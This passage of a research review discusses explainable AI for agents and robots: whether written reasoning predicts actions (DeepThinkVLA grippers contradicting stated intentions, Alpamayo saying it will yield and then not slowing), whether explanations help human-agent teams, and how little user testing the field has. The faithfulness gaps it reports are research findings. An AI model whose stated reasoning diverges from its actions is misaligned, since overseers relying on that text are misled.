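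*Why2Speak* (2026) directly rewards a model for depending on its written reasoning when it decides whether to intervene. A correct decision earns 1 point, or 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. The bonus encourages the model to use its reasoning, but it doesn't depend on the reasoning's content. The paper therefore also tests the model with neutral filler in place of the reasoning, which can show whether the content matters or only the extra text.

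### Whether robots do what they write

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested two policies that write out their reasoning before they act. One of them, DeepThinkVLA, controls a simulated robot arm and writes a new description and intention before every ten steps of movement. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to tie its actions more closely to its reasoning.

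About 81% of its texts included an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper then moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and moved by no more than 2 mm in the remaining 76.1%. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since a robot can write "pick up the bowl" while its hand is still moving toward it. The contradictions are harder to excuse. When the text was about releasing an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

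Karnik and colleagues also replaced the robot's text with other text and ran the same 100 attempts each time.

| Text given to the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own reasoning with the intended action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though the test could have missed effects of up to about 10 percentage points. Replacing the text changed around a fifth of the gripper commands, so the text did influence the robot, but these changes had no clear connection with the content of the new text.

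*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same policy. The robot was given a corrupted instruction, which lowered its success rate. Supplying the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. The results probably differ because the robot needs the text only when it can't get the goal from anywhere else. In the tests by Karnik and colleagues, the robot still had the original instruction, so it could ignore a bad text.

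Karnik and colleagues built a program that steers a model's reasoning towards correct statements while the model is writing. The driving policy, Alpamayo 1.5, responded better than DeepThinkVLA. In 300 difficult scenes, its collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7% without any change to the driving model. With DeepThinkVLA, the same technique raised the accuracy of statements about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate stayed at about 78%.

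Even Alpamayo's text doesn't reliably predict its driving. In one of the scenes that Foutter and colleagues edited, it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls a mismatch between a written plan and the outcome of the robot's actions a faithfulness gap. According to Karnik and colleagues, the paper's method generates several possible movements and chooses one that follows the plan. The text then better predicts what the robot will do, even if it didn't cause the robot to propose that movement.

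### Whether explanations help people work with agents

A faithful explanation may still be of little use to the person who receives it. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook together in a cramped kitchen. The upper level of the agent's policy picks one of twelve subtasks, and the lower level carries it out. The explanations reported the chosen subtask in sentences like "I want to put onion in pot", so they came directly from the agent's decision.

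The upper level makes a new choice at every step, and pilot users found constant announcements confusing. The program therefore made announcements only at useful moments, such as when the person was blocking the agent's way, and at least six seconds apart. In the main study, 14 people saw the explanations as text, 10 heard them and 14 got none. Everyone played four rounds of 80 seconds.

The explanations brought no statistically significant benefit. People without them averaged 125 points, and people with them averaged 114 (p = 0.14). Ratings of workload and of the agent as a partner didn't differ significantly either. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The difference in scores was about half a standard deviation, and a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size needs roughly

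2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

people in each group.

Scores rose by 11.2 points per round for people who heard the explanations, 8.0 for those who read them and 5.4 for those who got no explanation. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster, but these differences weren't significant. The groups with explanations didn't end up ahead, so they had probably started lower, and part of their faster improvement may have been catching up. Most participants were also experienced gamers, who may work out a partner's habits without help.

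The agent sometimes changed its subtask halfway through, so its actions no longer matched what it had announced. The announcement was true when the agent made it. A faithful report of a plan can therefore mislead a partner if the plan changes before the next report.

Earlier studies that asked people to predict an agent's behaviour had better results. Wells and Bednarz describe an experiment by Iyer and colleagues in which attention maps that highlighted whole objects helped people predict a Pac-Man agent's next move. In a study by Madumal and colleagues with 120 participants, explanations of cause and effect improved people's understanding of an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II, but not their trust in it. Being able to predict a partner's next move may not make the team better, particularly in a fast game where reading or listening to explanations takes attention away from playing.

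People may also stop paying attention to explanations. Wells and Bednarz describe experiments by Pynadath and colleagues in which a robot advised people on a simulated military mission, for instance on whether to put on armour before entering a building. Some explanations included the robot's weaknesses, such as failing to detect gunmen 30% of the time. When the robot was always right, participants didn't question its decisions, and some may have ignored its explanations.

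Wells and Bednarz treat this as an example of overreliance. Following a robot that is always right does no harm, but if the robot later meets a situation it can't handle, people who have stopped reading its explanations will miss the one that could have warned them. Explanations also have to help people choose, since those that left participants unsure what to do next were as ineffective as no explanation.

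### How thin the evidence is

Most methods have not been tested with users. Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of the 25 papers they reviewed, and some of the others didn't describe who took part. In the larger and more recent survey by Saulières, 55 of 238 papers (23%) included a user study, compared with 32% in the earlier review, so there is no sign that user testing has become more common. Also, only 55 of the 238 papers compared their explanations with those of another method, and the field has no shared measures for doing so.

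The tasks are also small. Wells and Bednarz judged that all 25 papers used what were effectively toy examples, and 16 of them used video games. Only six tried their method in more than one situation. The tasks are small partly because the number of combinations of states and actions grows very quickly as tasks get larger. For RARE, the system that infers which parts of the reward a person doesn't know, a reward with 20 parts gives about a million possibilities (2²⁰). Collecting people's words adds another difficulty. Pausing after every move to collect a spoken reason was feasible in Frogger, but Wells and Bednarz expect it to be arduous in larger games.

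Saulières counted 90 works that explain single actions, 176 that explain whole policies and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions. Yet someone who watches a robot move its empty hand to the middle of the table usually wants to know what the robot is about to do there.
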